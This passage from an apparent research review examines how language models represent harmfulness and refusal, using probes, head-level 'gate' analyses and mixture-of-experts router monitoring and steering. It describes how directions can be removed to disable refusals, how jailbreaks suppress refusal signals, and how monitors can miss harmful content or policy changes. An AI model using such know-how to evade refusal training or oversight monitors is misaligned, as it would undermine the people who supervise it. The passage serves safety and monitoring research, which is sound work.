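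Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the two apart. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

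The harmfulness direction therefore led to a refusal in one setting and an affirmative answer in the other, as a changed judgement about the cake would. By the selection test, it looks like an input to a later computation. The refusal direction favoured negative words in both settings, so it seems to act more directly on the output. On the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that this direction may simply elicit refusal words rather than a "true refusal". That could still be enough to control behaviour, since a model that has started with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to decline.

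The evidence for the harmfulness direction varies by model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a version of the same test that reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result disappeared when the added vector was the same size as the random controls, so only the Qwen result supports a causal role.

The harmfulness signal may be more useful for monitoring than the refusal signal. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Zhao and colleagues tested a detector built from the harmfulness signal on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. In Qwen2, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness signal also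 remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful instructions.

### Why perfect probe accuracy can mean nothing

If recognition and response are separate, detecting a sensitive topic with a probe does little to predict what the model will do next. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied this using political censorship in nine open models from five laboratories. At every layer tested, the probes separated 24 questions on topics sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, from 24 matched questions on other subjects with 100% accuracy.

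Frank then shuffled the labels at random, so that there was nothing real to learn, and trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B. The probe still scored 100% from the third layer onwards.

The reason is that the probe had 48 examples and 4,096 adjustable weights. Suppose three prompts give the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). We can get a perfect score for any labels by copying them into the first three weights. If a fourth prompt gives (0, 0, 0, 1), those examples don't help the probe classify it, because none of them constrained the fourth weight. Real activations are less tidy, but a linear probe can usually fit any labelling when there are far more dimensions than prompts.

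Testing on held-out prompts removes this advantage. On those prompts, the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while probes trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100%. Frank also trained the probes on five political topics and tested them on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. A probe trained without questions about Tibet can classify them only if they share something with the questions about the other topics.

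These scores are probably slightly too high. Some held-out topics had only two test prompts, and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Accuracy averaged over a fixed band of middle and late layers fell to 79% in GLM-4-9B and 83% in Phi-4-mini, although most other models stayed within six points of their best-layer accuracy.

### The same topic, different policies

Although all these models represented the sensitive topics in a readable form, they responded to them very differently. Four models answered the same 16 questions in Chinese twice, once normally and once with an unrelated direction removed, which did not change the pattern of answers. Human reviewers coded all 32 answers from each model. Qwen2.5-7B framed its answers as party propaganda 94% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-7B 78% of the time. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered accurately 88% of the time,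 while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was evasive 59% of the time. Responses also varied with language, as GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of them in Chinese.

In Frank's account, the model detects a topic, routes it to a response policy, and then generates an answer under that policy. "Routing" here describes how behaviour changes under intervention. Frank says explicitly that these experiments did not locate a physical component that performs the routing.

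The main evidence for the middle stage comes from four models in which Frank removed the political direction, the average difference between the sensitive and control prompts. In GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, Frank reports that refusals disappeared and that the models answered without substituting a wrong event. The human-coded answers changed less than this suggests. Of 32 answers, the number that were accurate rose from 15 to 17 after the edit, and the number that were evasive fell from six to four. As a control, Frank removed random directions and directions for sentiment and formality, and the refusal rate never changed by more than 8.3 percentage points.

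Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and 20% gave the wrong date. Frank concludes that this model's political direction also carries factual knowledge, so removing the policy also removes some knowledge of the topic. The 96 answers covered a range of edit strengths, including some that made the text incoherent, so the size of the edit may explain part of the damage. Even so, the result suggests that blocking a policy by deleting the direction that seems to trigger it can also damage what the model knows about the topic.

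The directions differed between models from different laboratories. In the Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi models that Frank compared, the political direction was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful requests. In GLM-4-9B the two nearly coincided in early layers, with a cosine of 0.93, but this fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions. The direction from Qwen3-8B had no useful effect in GLM-4-9B, where refusals went from five in 48 to four. An overseer would therefore have to find the direction again for each model, and the result could depend on the choice of prompts.

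A refusal monitor can also miss a change of policy altogether. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused one and Qwen3-8B refused four. Two later Qwen3.5 models refused none, so a monitor trained on refusal would have detected nothing in them. Over the same generations, the average slant of the answers rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00, on a scale where 5 means pure party talking points. An AI judge assigned these scores, and Frank found in a related task that the same judge labelled answers as politically evasive far more often than a human did. The exact scores are therefore doubtful, but there is no sign that the newer models answered more openly after they stopped refusing.

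### Which parts of the network turn recognition into refusal?

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the conversion in 18 pairs of models, each a base model and the chat model trained from it. At every layer, they measured how well a probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the output of the attention heads or only the output of the feed-forward block. For each output, they also measured how much it raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones.

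Harmfulness was easier to read from attention than from the feed-forward blocks in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, the feed-forward blocks did more than attention to favour refusal, mostly near the end of the network. Chat training strengthened this feed-forward contribution in every pair of base and chat models without making harmfulness systematically easier to read. The base models could already distinguish harmful requests, and training mainly added a connection to refusal. When Weng and colleagues disturbed the early attention outputs and then restored the later feed-forward outputs to their normal values, much of the effect on refusal disappeared, as we would expect if the influence passes through those blocks.

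*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) seems to contradict part of this. It reports that the feed-forward blocks write towards the refusal direction about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, and that attention supplies the part that depends on content. However, it compared each component's output with a direction inside the network, while the other study converted the residual stream into scores for words. Attention might set the internal direction according to content, after which late feed-forward blocks turn it into words such as "sorry". This explanation is a guess that would need its own test.

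Weng and colleagues also followed the two signals through the written reasoning of six Qwen models. The harmfulness signal stayed readable throughout, though less clearly in the middle. The contribution to refusal was still weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped just before the first word of the answer. A monitor that looked for refusal during the reasoning would therefore find very little, even in a model about to refuse.

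The decision may also stay open while the model reasons. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning into GPT-OSS-20B that treated a harmless request as suspect, the model refused in all seven cases tested. Some refusals could also be reversed. These are small samples from one model, but they suggest that a reading taken at the end of the prompt can be out of date by the time a reasoning model answers.

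### A gate and its amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examines individual attention heads rather than directions. In this account, a "gate" head in the middle of the network responds to sensitive content and writes a signal, which later "amplifier" heads strengthen in the direction of refusal. Frank searched for these heads in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using political questions and harmful requests, and paired each sensitive prompt with a matched control. For example, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" was paired with the same question about the Berlin Wall.

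The search used four methods, and each answers a different question.

- Attribution measures how much a head's output directly raises the scores of refusal words over the start of an ordinary answer. It changes nothing in the model.
- A directional intervention weakens the part of a head's activation that lies along the direction for sensitive content. The result is the change in how likely the model finds the answer it gave to the control prompt.
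- Interchange swaps a head's whole activation between the sensitive and control prompts, and uses the same measure of likelihood.
- Knockout removes a head's contribution and then repeats the attribution for later heads, to see which of them depended on it.

Attribution alone misses the gate because it measures only a head's direct contribution to the output. Suppose a gate writes the number 1 into a dimension of the residual stream that has no direct effect on the word scores. Five later heads read that number, and each adds 0.2 to the score for refusal. Attribution gives the gate 0 and each later head 0.2. But if we remove the gate, the later heads have nothing to read, and their combined contribution of 1 disappears.

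In Qwen3-8B, the head that Frank identified as the gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by attribution and supplied less than 1% of the total. It ranked sixth in the directional test, where heads in later layers did best. In the interchange test, it ranked first among the ten candidates Frank tested.

Interchange swaps a head's activation between a run on a sensitive prompt and a run on a control prompt. The sensitive prompt makes the control answer less likely. Necessity is the share of that drop in likelihood that disappears when the head receives its control activation during the sensitive run. Sufficiency is the share that appears when the head receives its sensitive activation during the control run.

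| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effect in Qwen3-8B is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times and never got a combined score as large. The knockout result is partly specific to this head. In a check on 20 pairs of prompts, removing it weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, while removing random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9%.

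The name "gate" still overstates the component's role, since it accounts for only 1% to 8% of the gap between the two prompts. Unlike in the two-number example, where the gate decided everything, most of the difference here reaches the output by other paths. These include the feed-forward blocks, which supplied about 23% of the direct attribution in Qwen3-8B on a varied set of questions and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. Knocking out the gate also had uneven effects. In Phi-4-mini, the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier contributed more after the gate was removed.

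The percentages are also hard to interpret because the gap probably reflects more than policy. Even a model with no censorship would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall, which would make the gate's share of the gap look too small. But swapping a head that carries information about the topic could also make the control answer more likely, and this would register as an effect on policy. Another difficulty is that Qwen3-8B seldom refused the 120 political questions. An automated count found nine refusals, and two human raters counted 22 and 44. Much of the evidence for its refusal gate therefore comes from questions that it answered in some form.

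### From internal effects to actual refusals

An overseer cares most about what the model then writes. Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini while it responded to harmful requests. Human raters who did not know which intervention was used judged 33 responses in each condition. Two raters agreed on 194 of the 198 responses, and a third settled the rest.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
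|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Intervening on the gate alone made almost no difference to behaviour. With 33 responses per condition, Frank can't exclude a modest effect, but the drop for the ten-head group is far too large to be chance. Intervening on 26 heads had less effect than intervening on ten, so the number of heads isn't all that matters. In Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on whole bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, by an automated count, although its gate had the largest necessity of the three in the internal tests.

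An overseer therefore probably couldn't guarantee refusal by setting the gate at one head, because the gate's activation alone moves the model only a small part of the way toward refusal. The same redundancy also helps, because damage to one head leaves refusal mostly intact.

The case is less clear for a monitor, which needs only a signal that reliably accompanies refusal. In a related test on 96 of the Phi-4-mini cases, Frank compared refusal with the whole residual stream's movement along a direction for sensitive content. The two had a correlation of 0.43 across all the interventions but −0.09 within each intervention, so the movement did not show which prompts the model would refuse. Refusal varied little within most interventions, so this result can't rule out a useful monitor, but it is a reason to test one against actual responses. Frank also found that altering the form of an input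 can weaken the gate's signal.

In other models, refusal may be spread even more widely across components. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the leading head accounted for 11.7% of the attention heads' specific contribution to refusal, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supplied 38% of what the network wrote at the point of decision.

The information that refusal depends on also seems to vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests, but only along a small set of directions associated with moral content. In OLMo-3, this reproduced 66% of the effect that a full swap had on moral judgements but only 24% of its effect on refusal, which seemed to depend on a narrower signal for harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar swap reproduced 79% of the effect on moral judgements and 85% of the effect on refusal. The OLMo-3 comparison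 rests on 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the difference includes zero. If the contrast holds up, a monitor for harmful content would track most of what refusal depends on in Llama-3.1-8B but only part of it in OLMo-3.

Reading more than one stage looks more promising than reading one head. Weng and colleagues combined an attention signal for harmfulness with a feed-forward signal for refusal to decide, before the model began its answer, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness, both or neither. They tested this in eight models on jailbreaks that had already succeeded and harmless requests that the models had already refused. Without reminders, the models complied with 96% of the jailbreaks and refused 89% of the harmless requests. Using both signals reduced these rates to 35% and 56%, compared with 40% and 74% for the harmfulness signal alone and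 37% and 67% for the refusal signal alone. Adding a safety reminder to every request reduced compliance with jailbreaks slightly further, to 30%, but the models then refused 85% of the harmless requests.

There is limited evidence that the findings about the gate and its amplifiers generalise. One author carried out both studies, in two domains, and the three fully analysed models have at most 8 billion parameters. None is a mixture-of-experts model, where the choice of experts might also carry a refusal signal. An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* reported the same pattern in twelve models of up to 72 billion parameters. The current version describes the results for nine of those as screens, which suggest candidate heads but do not show that later heads depend on them. In Llama-3.3-70B, two screening methods picked heads 51 layers apart. The experiments also do not involve a model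 that has learned to evade a monitor.

### Answer, refuse or report a conflict

Sometimes a model should refuse a harmless request because it lacks evidence. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, studied systems that retrieve documents and then answer from them. For each of 2,391 questions, they prepared three sets of five documents. One set contained the answer, one did not, and one contained two contradictory answers. The model should answer in the first case, refuse in the second and report the conflict in the third. They replaced the real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't rely on memory.

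A probe on a single layer, usually in the middle of the network, identified the right policy between 69% and 91% of the time across 16 models. Chance was 33%, and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 33%. Most of the models chose the right policy far less often when Huq and colleagues instructed them to refuse or report a conflict where appropriate. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, never did better than 34% when instructed, although a probe on its activations reached 91%. Some of the models had no instruction training, so it isn't surprising that they ignored the instructions. But the gap is another case where a network contains a distinction that its responses don't reflect.

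The probe was less reliable when the setting changed. Its accuracy dropped when the question came before the documents instead of after them. On natural examples from another dataset, with only two classes, four probes scored between 84% and 92%. On a measure that weights both classes equally, they scored only 0.63 to 0.65, which suggests they did much worse on the rarer class.

Huq and colleagues then tested whether the mid-layer state affects later processing. They took pairs of examples that called for different policies and copied the state at one layer from one example into the other. Probes on later layers often switched to predicting the policy of the example that supplied the state. In models trained to follow instructions, this happened more than 70% of the time when the state came from a "refuse" or "conflict" example and was copied into an "answer" example. Copying a state from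 an "answer" example into a "refuse" example had a smaller effect.

These switches are weaker evidence than they seem. Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so probes at those layers may have detected only the state that the experimenters inserted.

The effect on the text is a better test of control, but the evidence from it is weaker. Between 63% and 83% of the responses differed substantially in wording from the originals, and almost none were garbled. But the wording can change without the policy changing, and the copied state may also have carried content from the other example's documents. Huq and colleagues conclude that the state can influence the text but does not fully explain it. Counting how often the patched models refused, answered or reported a conflict in line with the copied state would show more directly whether that state selects the policy.

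## Can the routers of mixture-of-experts models be read or steered for safety?

Frank searched more than a thousand attention heads in Qwen3-8B for a refusal gate and found one that accounted for about 1% of the effect. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have gates built in, so nobody has to search for them. Each MoE layer has a router, a small matrix that scores a set of sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Overseers with access to the model can log these scores, called router logits, with almost no extra computation, and can change which experts run by adding a number to a score. A method that worked would apply widely. When Ye and colleagues checked one ranking site, the top ten models with published architectures were all MoE models.

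### How a router chooses experts

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token when it reaches the router, and let $W$ be the router's matrix, with one row per expert. Multiplying each row by the residual stream gives the router logits $z$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, which form a set $T$, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those experts compute:

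$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, f_i(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

This is the general routing equation with every gate outside $T$ at exactly zero. Some models choose the top $k$ before applying the softmax, as Do, Le and Tran explain in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026). With rescaling, the order makes no difference, because the sum over all experts cancels out.

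*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) lists the settings of several recent models. In each of its 36 layers, GPT-OSS-120B has 128 experts and uses 4 of them per token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers, each with 256 experts, and uses 8 of them per token. It also has a shared expert that runs on every token, so changing the router logits cannot switch it off.

For example, suppose a router has two experts, its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the residual stream is (2, 1, 5). The logits are 2 and 1, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the router keeps only one expert, it keeps the first.

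### What the router cannot see

Both rows multiply the third number by zero, so changing the 5 to −5 or 500 would leave the logits at 2 and 1.

The third number doesn't affect the first router's choice, but it can affect the next router's, because the chosen expert receives all three numbers. Suppose the expert copies the third number into the second dimension by adding (0, 5, 0), so that the residual stream becomes (2, 6, 5). If the next layer's router has the same two rows, its logits are 2 and 6, and it chooses the second expert. If the third number were −5 instead, the first expert would add (0, −5, 0), the next router's logits would be 2 and −4, and it would choose the first expert.

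Ye and colleagues make this split for any MoE layer:

$$h = h_{\text{visible}} + h_{\text{hidden}}, \qquad W h_{\text{hidden}} = 0$$

The visible part is the component of $h$ in the span of the router's rows, and the hidden part is the component perpendicular to those rows. In the example, these are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The router's weights alone determine the split, so it requires no training. The visible part has at most one dimension per expert, which means at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B.

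They applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and trained probes to predict which expert would get the highest score.

| Probe reads | Top expert in this layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Hidden part | about 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% confirms that the split works as intended. The hidden part cannot affect this layer's choice, but it can still be correlated with the visible part, which explains the 67% below. This correlation arises because one fact about the text is usually represented along many directions. The result is an unusually clear example of a probe predicting a decision from information that played no part in making it.

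The right-hand column shows that the hidden part predicts the next router's choice better than the visible part does. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts turn hidden content into the signal that drives the next router. They also say the visible part contains almost no information about the next choice. That claim is too strong, since a random guess among 32 to 128 experts would be right only 1% to 3% of the time.

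The signal that drives routing changes from layer to layer. Visible parts in adjacent layers were much less alike than hidden parts, whose cosine similarity settled between 0.75 and 0.90. Some of this difference follows from the definition, because each layer has its own router. Even an unchanged residual stream would have a different visible part in the next layer if the two routers had different rows. The cause hardly matters to an overseer, because either way a direction that determines one router's choice may have no effect on the next router.

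An overseer who monitored a single router would therefore see only a small part of the residual stream. Even if that router's reading looked normal, information that a request is harmful could be entirely in the part the router doesn't read, pass through the chosen expert, and affect routing only in later layers.

### Paths carry more meaning than single experts

One expert usually handles many unrelated kinds of token. Ye and colleagues found clearer patterns when they tracked each token's path, their term for the sequence of its top experts across several layers. They ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through GPT-OSS-20B and grouped the tokens whose paths matched in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B,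 a colon's path differed visibly depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked the type of a variable in Python code.

Some of this coherence is expected. One layer with 32 experts can sort tokens into only 32 groups, but nine such layers allow about 35 trillion combinations, and tokens that match on all nine are likely to have something in common. Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment to remove this advantage. They clustered the visible part, the hidden part and the whole residual stream in the same way, with 32 clusters per layer, and grouped tokens that stayed together across the same nine layers. At least 95% of the groups from each source were interpretable. But ten tokens sampled from a hidden-part group included only 1.1 different tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for a visible-part group. The visible part seems to group tokens by what they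 do in a sentence, and the hidden part by which word they are.

Language, word identity and position were also mostly in the hidden part, especially in the middle layers. A monitor that reads routers might therefore transfer between languages better than one reading the whole residual stream, although Ye and colleagues did not test this for safety. It would have to combine many layers to benefit from paths.

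### Does forcing a path change what the model writes?

Ye and colleagues left open whether an overseer could steer a model through its routing. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded the expert that a group of tokens used most often in each layer. Then, while the model was generating text, they added a constant to the router logits of those experts across a band of layers. This put the favoured expert among the eight selected in each of those layers, and the router chose the other seven as usual.

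They first tested the colon in Python code, after which the model normally writes a type such as "int". When they forced that colon onto the path of a colon in a clock time, digits rose from 9% of the output to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. The forced path may only have made digits more likely, rather than switching the model from one format to another, since none of the four continuations they print looks like a time of day, and one is "188108824081". Choosing another expert in an MoE model always changes which computation runs, but that expert's own contribution can still be just to make certain words more likely.

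The digits already written also seem to have led the model to write more. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%.

Paths for topics had a much weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. The path raised the probability of English religious words to seven times its level under a random path, which shows that it carries some meaning across languages, but the probability stayed below 1%. A path for money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but these words made up only about 1% of the text, no more than under a random path. Of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly. The religion path raised the probability of religious words to only 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE and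 had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Even these effects required an unnaturally large weight on one expert. The top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42 in the sum, and the added constant raised this to about 0.96, so that one expert nearly replaced the mixture of eight. With the religion expert set close to a normal top weight, religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as without steering. With all eight experts nominally at equal weight, the effect disappeared. Random experts with the same weight did not produce it either, so the identity of the expert matters, but including it among the eight is not enough. As with the oversized function vectors of Shih and colleagues, it is unclear whether a successful intervention resembles anything the model does by itself.

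### Steering towards safer experts

A safety intervention does not need to reproduce a natural state if it reliably prevents harm. The best-known method is SteerMoE, which Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*. They start from pairs of texts that contain the same harmful question, followed in one case by a refusal and in the other by a harmful answer. For each expert, they count how often the router chooses it in each kind of reply and subtract the two rates:

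$$\Delta_i = \frac{\text{refusal tokens sent to expert } i}{\text{all refusal tokens}} - \frac{\text{harmful-answer tokens sent to expert } i}{\text{all harmful-answer tokens}}$$

An expert that handles 300 of 1,000 refusal tokens and 100 of 1,000 tokens from harmful answers scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. To make the model safer, the method promotes the experts with the highest scores or suppresses those with the lowest. Promotion raises an expert's router score slightly above the highest router score in its layer, so the router must select it. Suppression sets the expert's router score slightly below the lowest in the layer.

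To make a model's answers follow a supplied document, Fayyaz and colleagues compare its routing on the same questions with and without the relevant document. A faithful answer follows the document even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, if the document states that Google developed the iPod, the faithful answer to "Who developed the iPod?" is Google.

Across six models, the paper reports that steering raised safety by up to 20 percentage points and faithfulness by up to 27. The largest safety gain was in Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose share of safe responses to one jailbreak rose from 7% to 27%, so nearly three quarters were still unsafe. Mixtral, an earlier open MoE model, improved from 66% to 80% on a set of 100 malicious instructions. GPT-OSS-120B already gave safe responses to every prompt in all four safety tests, so steering could not improve its scores. In a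 separate check, the models still answered all 100 harmless instructions.

Faithfulness improved in more of the tests. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 28% to 45% when documents contradicted each other and from 81% to 97% on a set of altered facts. The effect was less consistent in the small model OLMoE, whose accuracy on the altered facts fell from 97% to 94%. The Qwen3 results also took a large intervention, in which Fayyaz and colleagues suppressed 500 of the model's 6,144 experts. They prefer suppression to promotion partly because the model can often use similar experts instead. This substitution protects the quality of the text, but it also means that an overseer could not rely on suppressing the experts that usually produce a harmful behaviour to remove it.

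The safety experts that this method finds may also have little to do with recognising harm. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, and the method compares only the replies, which are either stock refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" or ordinary answers. Experts that specialise in apologetic phrases would therefore score highly. Promoting them could still produce refusals, much as the refusal direction of Zhao and colleagues produces them by favouring a refusal's opening words.

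te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, use more of the routing information. They train a small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order, to predict from all the router logits in a conversation whether the model will respond safely. They then search for a fixed set of additions to the logits that would make this network predict safety, drop the small ones, and apply the rest while the model processes the prompt.

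Te Lintelo and colleagues make small additions to the router's scores, whereas SteerMoE forces the choice of experts. Suppose a router keeps the two highest-scoring of three experts, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4. Adding 0.2 to the third score moves that expert into second place, so the router selects it. On another token, with scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the same addition doesn't change the selection. The input therefore still determines most of the routing. When te Lintelo and colleagues forced the choice instead, the average success rate of their defence fell from 83.9% to 69.0%.

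They tested the method on jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, and counted a success when the model gave no harmful response. Averaged over seven models, the success rate rose from 52.5% without steering to 83.9% with it. SteerMoE, which its developers had evaluated on single requests, reached 58.4% on the same test. Against an attacker that adapted to the models' replies, the method raised the success rate in three models from 30.7% to 74.3%.

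Steering also increased refusals of harmless prompts by 3.3 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy on three general tests by 3.8 points. Its strength had to be tuned carefully for each model. In tuning runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the success rate reached 89.2% at a strength of 1.75 but fell to 23.1% at a strength of 2, well below the rate without steering. Developers would probably also have to retune the strength after many model updates.

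### Reading the router without steering it

An overseer can read a router's signal without using it to steer the model. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares reading with steering in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, two MoE models that accept images as well as text. It uses the HoliSafe benchmark, in which a request can be harmful because of its text, its image, or the combination of the two when each is harmless alone.

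The detector combines the router logits from every layer at the last token of the prompt into one list. A linear probe trained on such lists estimates the probability that the request is unsafe. If the probability is at least 0.4, the system returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual, with its routing unchanged. The detector for Qwen3-VL has only 6,145 trainable parameters.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also steered the experts most associated with refusal, at two strengths. The table shows results at the better strength for each model. All figures are percentages, and lower is better except in the last row.

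| | Qwen3-VL, unmodified | Qwen3-VL, steered | Qwen3-VL, detector | Kimi-VL, unmodified | Kimi-VL, steered | Kimi-VL, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 33.6 | 32.1 | 4.4 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 5.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| Harmful combinations missed | 50.5 | 45.0 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe images with harmless text missed | 84.5 | 83.5 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 13.5 |
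| General accuracy | 43.0 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 37.0 |

The detector greatly reduced total error in both models, while steering barely changed it. The detector did worst on unsafe images with harmless text, where it missed about one request in seven.

However, the total gives equal weight to five categories of requests, four of which are harmful, so false refusals count for only a fifth of it. They would matter far more in ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer. On harmless requests alone, the detector made both systems worse, and Kimi-VL's refusals quadrupled.

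False refusals probably also explain the loss of general accuracy, which Yang and colleagues measured with exam questions about images. The detector doesn't alter the answers it lets through. Kimi-VL's accuracy fell from 43% to 37%, about the drop we would see if the detector blocked one in seven of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

The benchmark also makes the unmodified models look more dangerous than they were. One of its unsafe requests asks about common features of modern kitchens and comes with a humorous picture labelled unsafe. A response passed only if it contained the wording of a refusal, so a harmless answer about kitchens counted as a failure. Yang and colleagues themselves warn against treating every mismatch with the labels as a harmful response. Scoring by wording also favours the detector, because its fixed refusal always matches.

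Without further training, the detector blocked every unsafe request in two other benchmarks. The unmodified models had answered 23% to 97% of them. This is encouraging, but both benchmarks contained only unsafe requests, so a detector that rejected anything unfamiliar would also have scored perfectly. The small loss on exam questions suggests that the Qwen3-VL detector was not doing this, though the evidence is less reassuring for Kimi-VL.

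A harder test left one kind of harm out of the training data. When the Qwen3-VL detector was trained without harmful combinations of harmless parts, it missed 32% of them instead of 2%. When it was trained without unsafe images paired with harmless text, it missed 83.4% of those, almost as many as the model answers with no detector. Anyone deploying such a detector would need training examples of each kind of harm and could not expect it to catch a new kind.

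The signal was spread widely through the network. A detector that used only the late layers refused 5.5% of harmless requests, the same share as a detector that used every layer, and missed 15% of the unsafe images with harmless text. A detector that used eight experts chosen at random from the 128 in each layer refused 10.7% of harmless requests and missed 17.0% of those images. A monitor for this purpose may therefore not need to follow a token's whole path. These experiments used groups of layers, so they don't show how well a detector would work with only one router.

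Router logits are also not the only place to find the signal. A probe on the residual stream after the last layer had a total error of 5.3% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 4.4% for the router logits. This is unsurprising, because a linear reader of router logits is a kind of linear probe on the residual stream. If $w$ is the list of learned weights for one layer, then

$$w \cdot z = w \cdot (Wh) = (W^{\top} w) \cdot h$$

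so the same reading could come from a probe on $h$ with the weights $W^{\top} w$. The router's advantage is that it has already compressed the residual stream to a few numbers per layer, which leaves fewer weights to learn. It gives the overseer a convenient place to read, but not access to information that other probes lack.

### Why a signal that reads well can steer badly

Yang and colleagues compared their detector's weights with the scores they had used to choose experts for steering. The weights and scores were almost uncorrelated in both models, and the experts chosen for steering accounted for only a small share of the detector's total weight.

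One reason is that the two methods measure different things. The detector learned to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, while the steering scores compared unsafe requests that the model refused with those it answered. A router logit that is equally high for every unsafe request is ideal for the detector but gets a steering score of zero, because it doesn't change with refusal. Zhao and colleagues found the same distinction between harmfulness and refusal in dense models.

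A detector can also give a large weight to an expert that has nothing to do with harm. Suppose one expert's logit is $n + 1$ for harmful prompts and $n$ for harmless ones, where $n$ depends only on the length of the prompt, and a second expert's logit is always $n$. The first logit is unreliable by itself, but subtracting the second from it leaves 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, so a good detector will give the two experts equally large weights with opposite signs. Changing the second expert's logit would alter the routing without giving the model any new reason to refuse.

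Steering also depends on the later layers to turn the altered routing into safer text, whereas with the detector, ordinary software handles the refusal. The detector can combine thousands of weak signals, while a steering method may change only a few experts.

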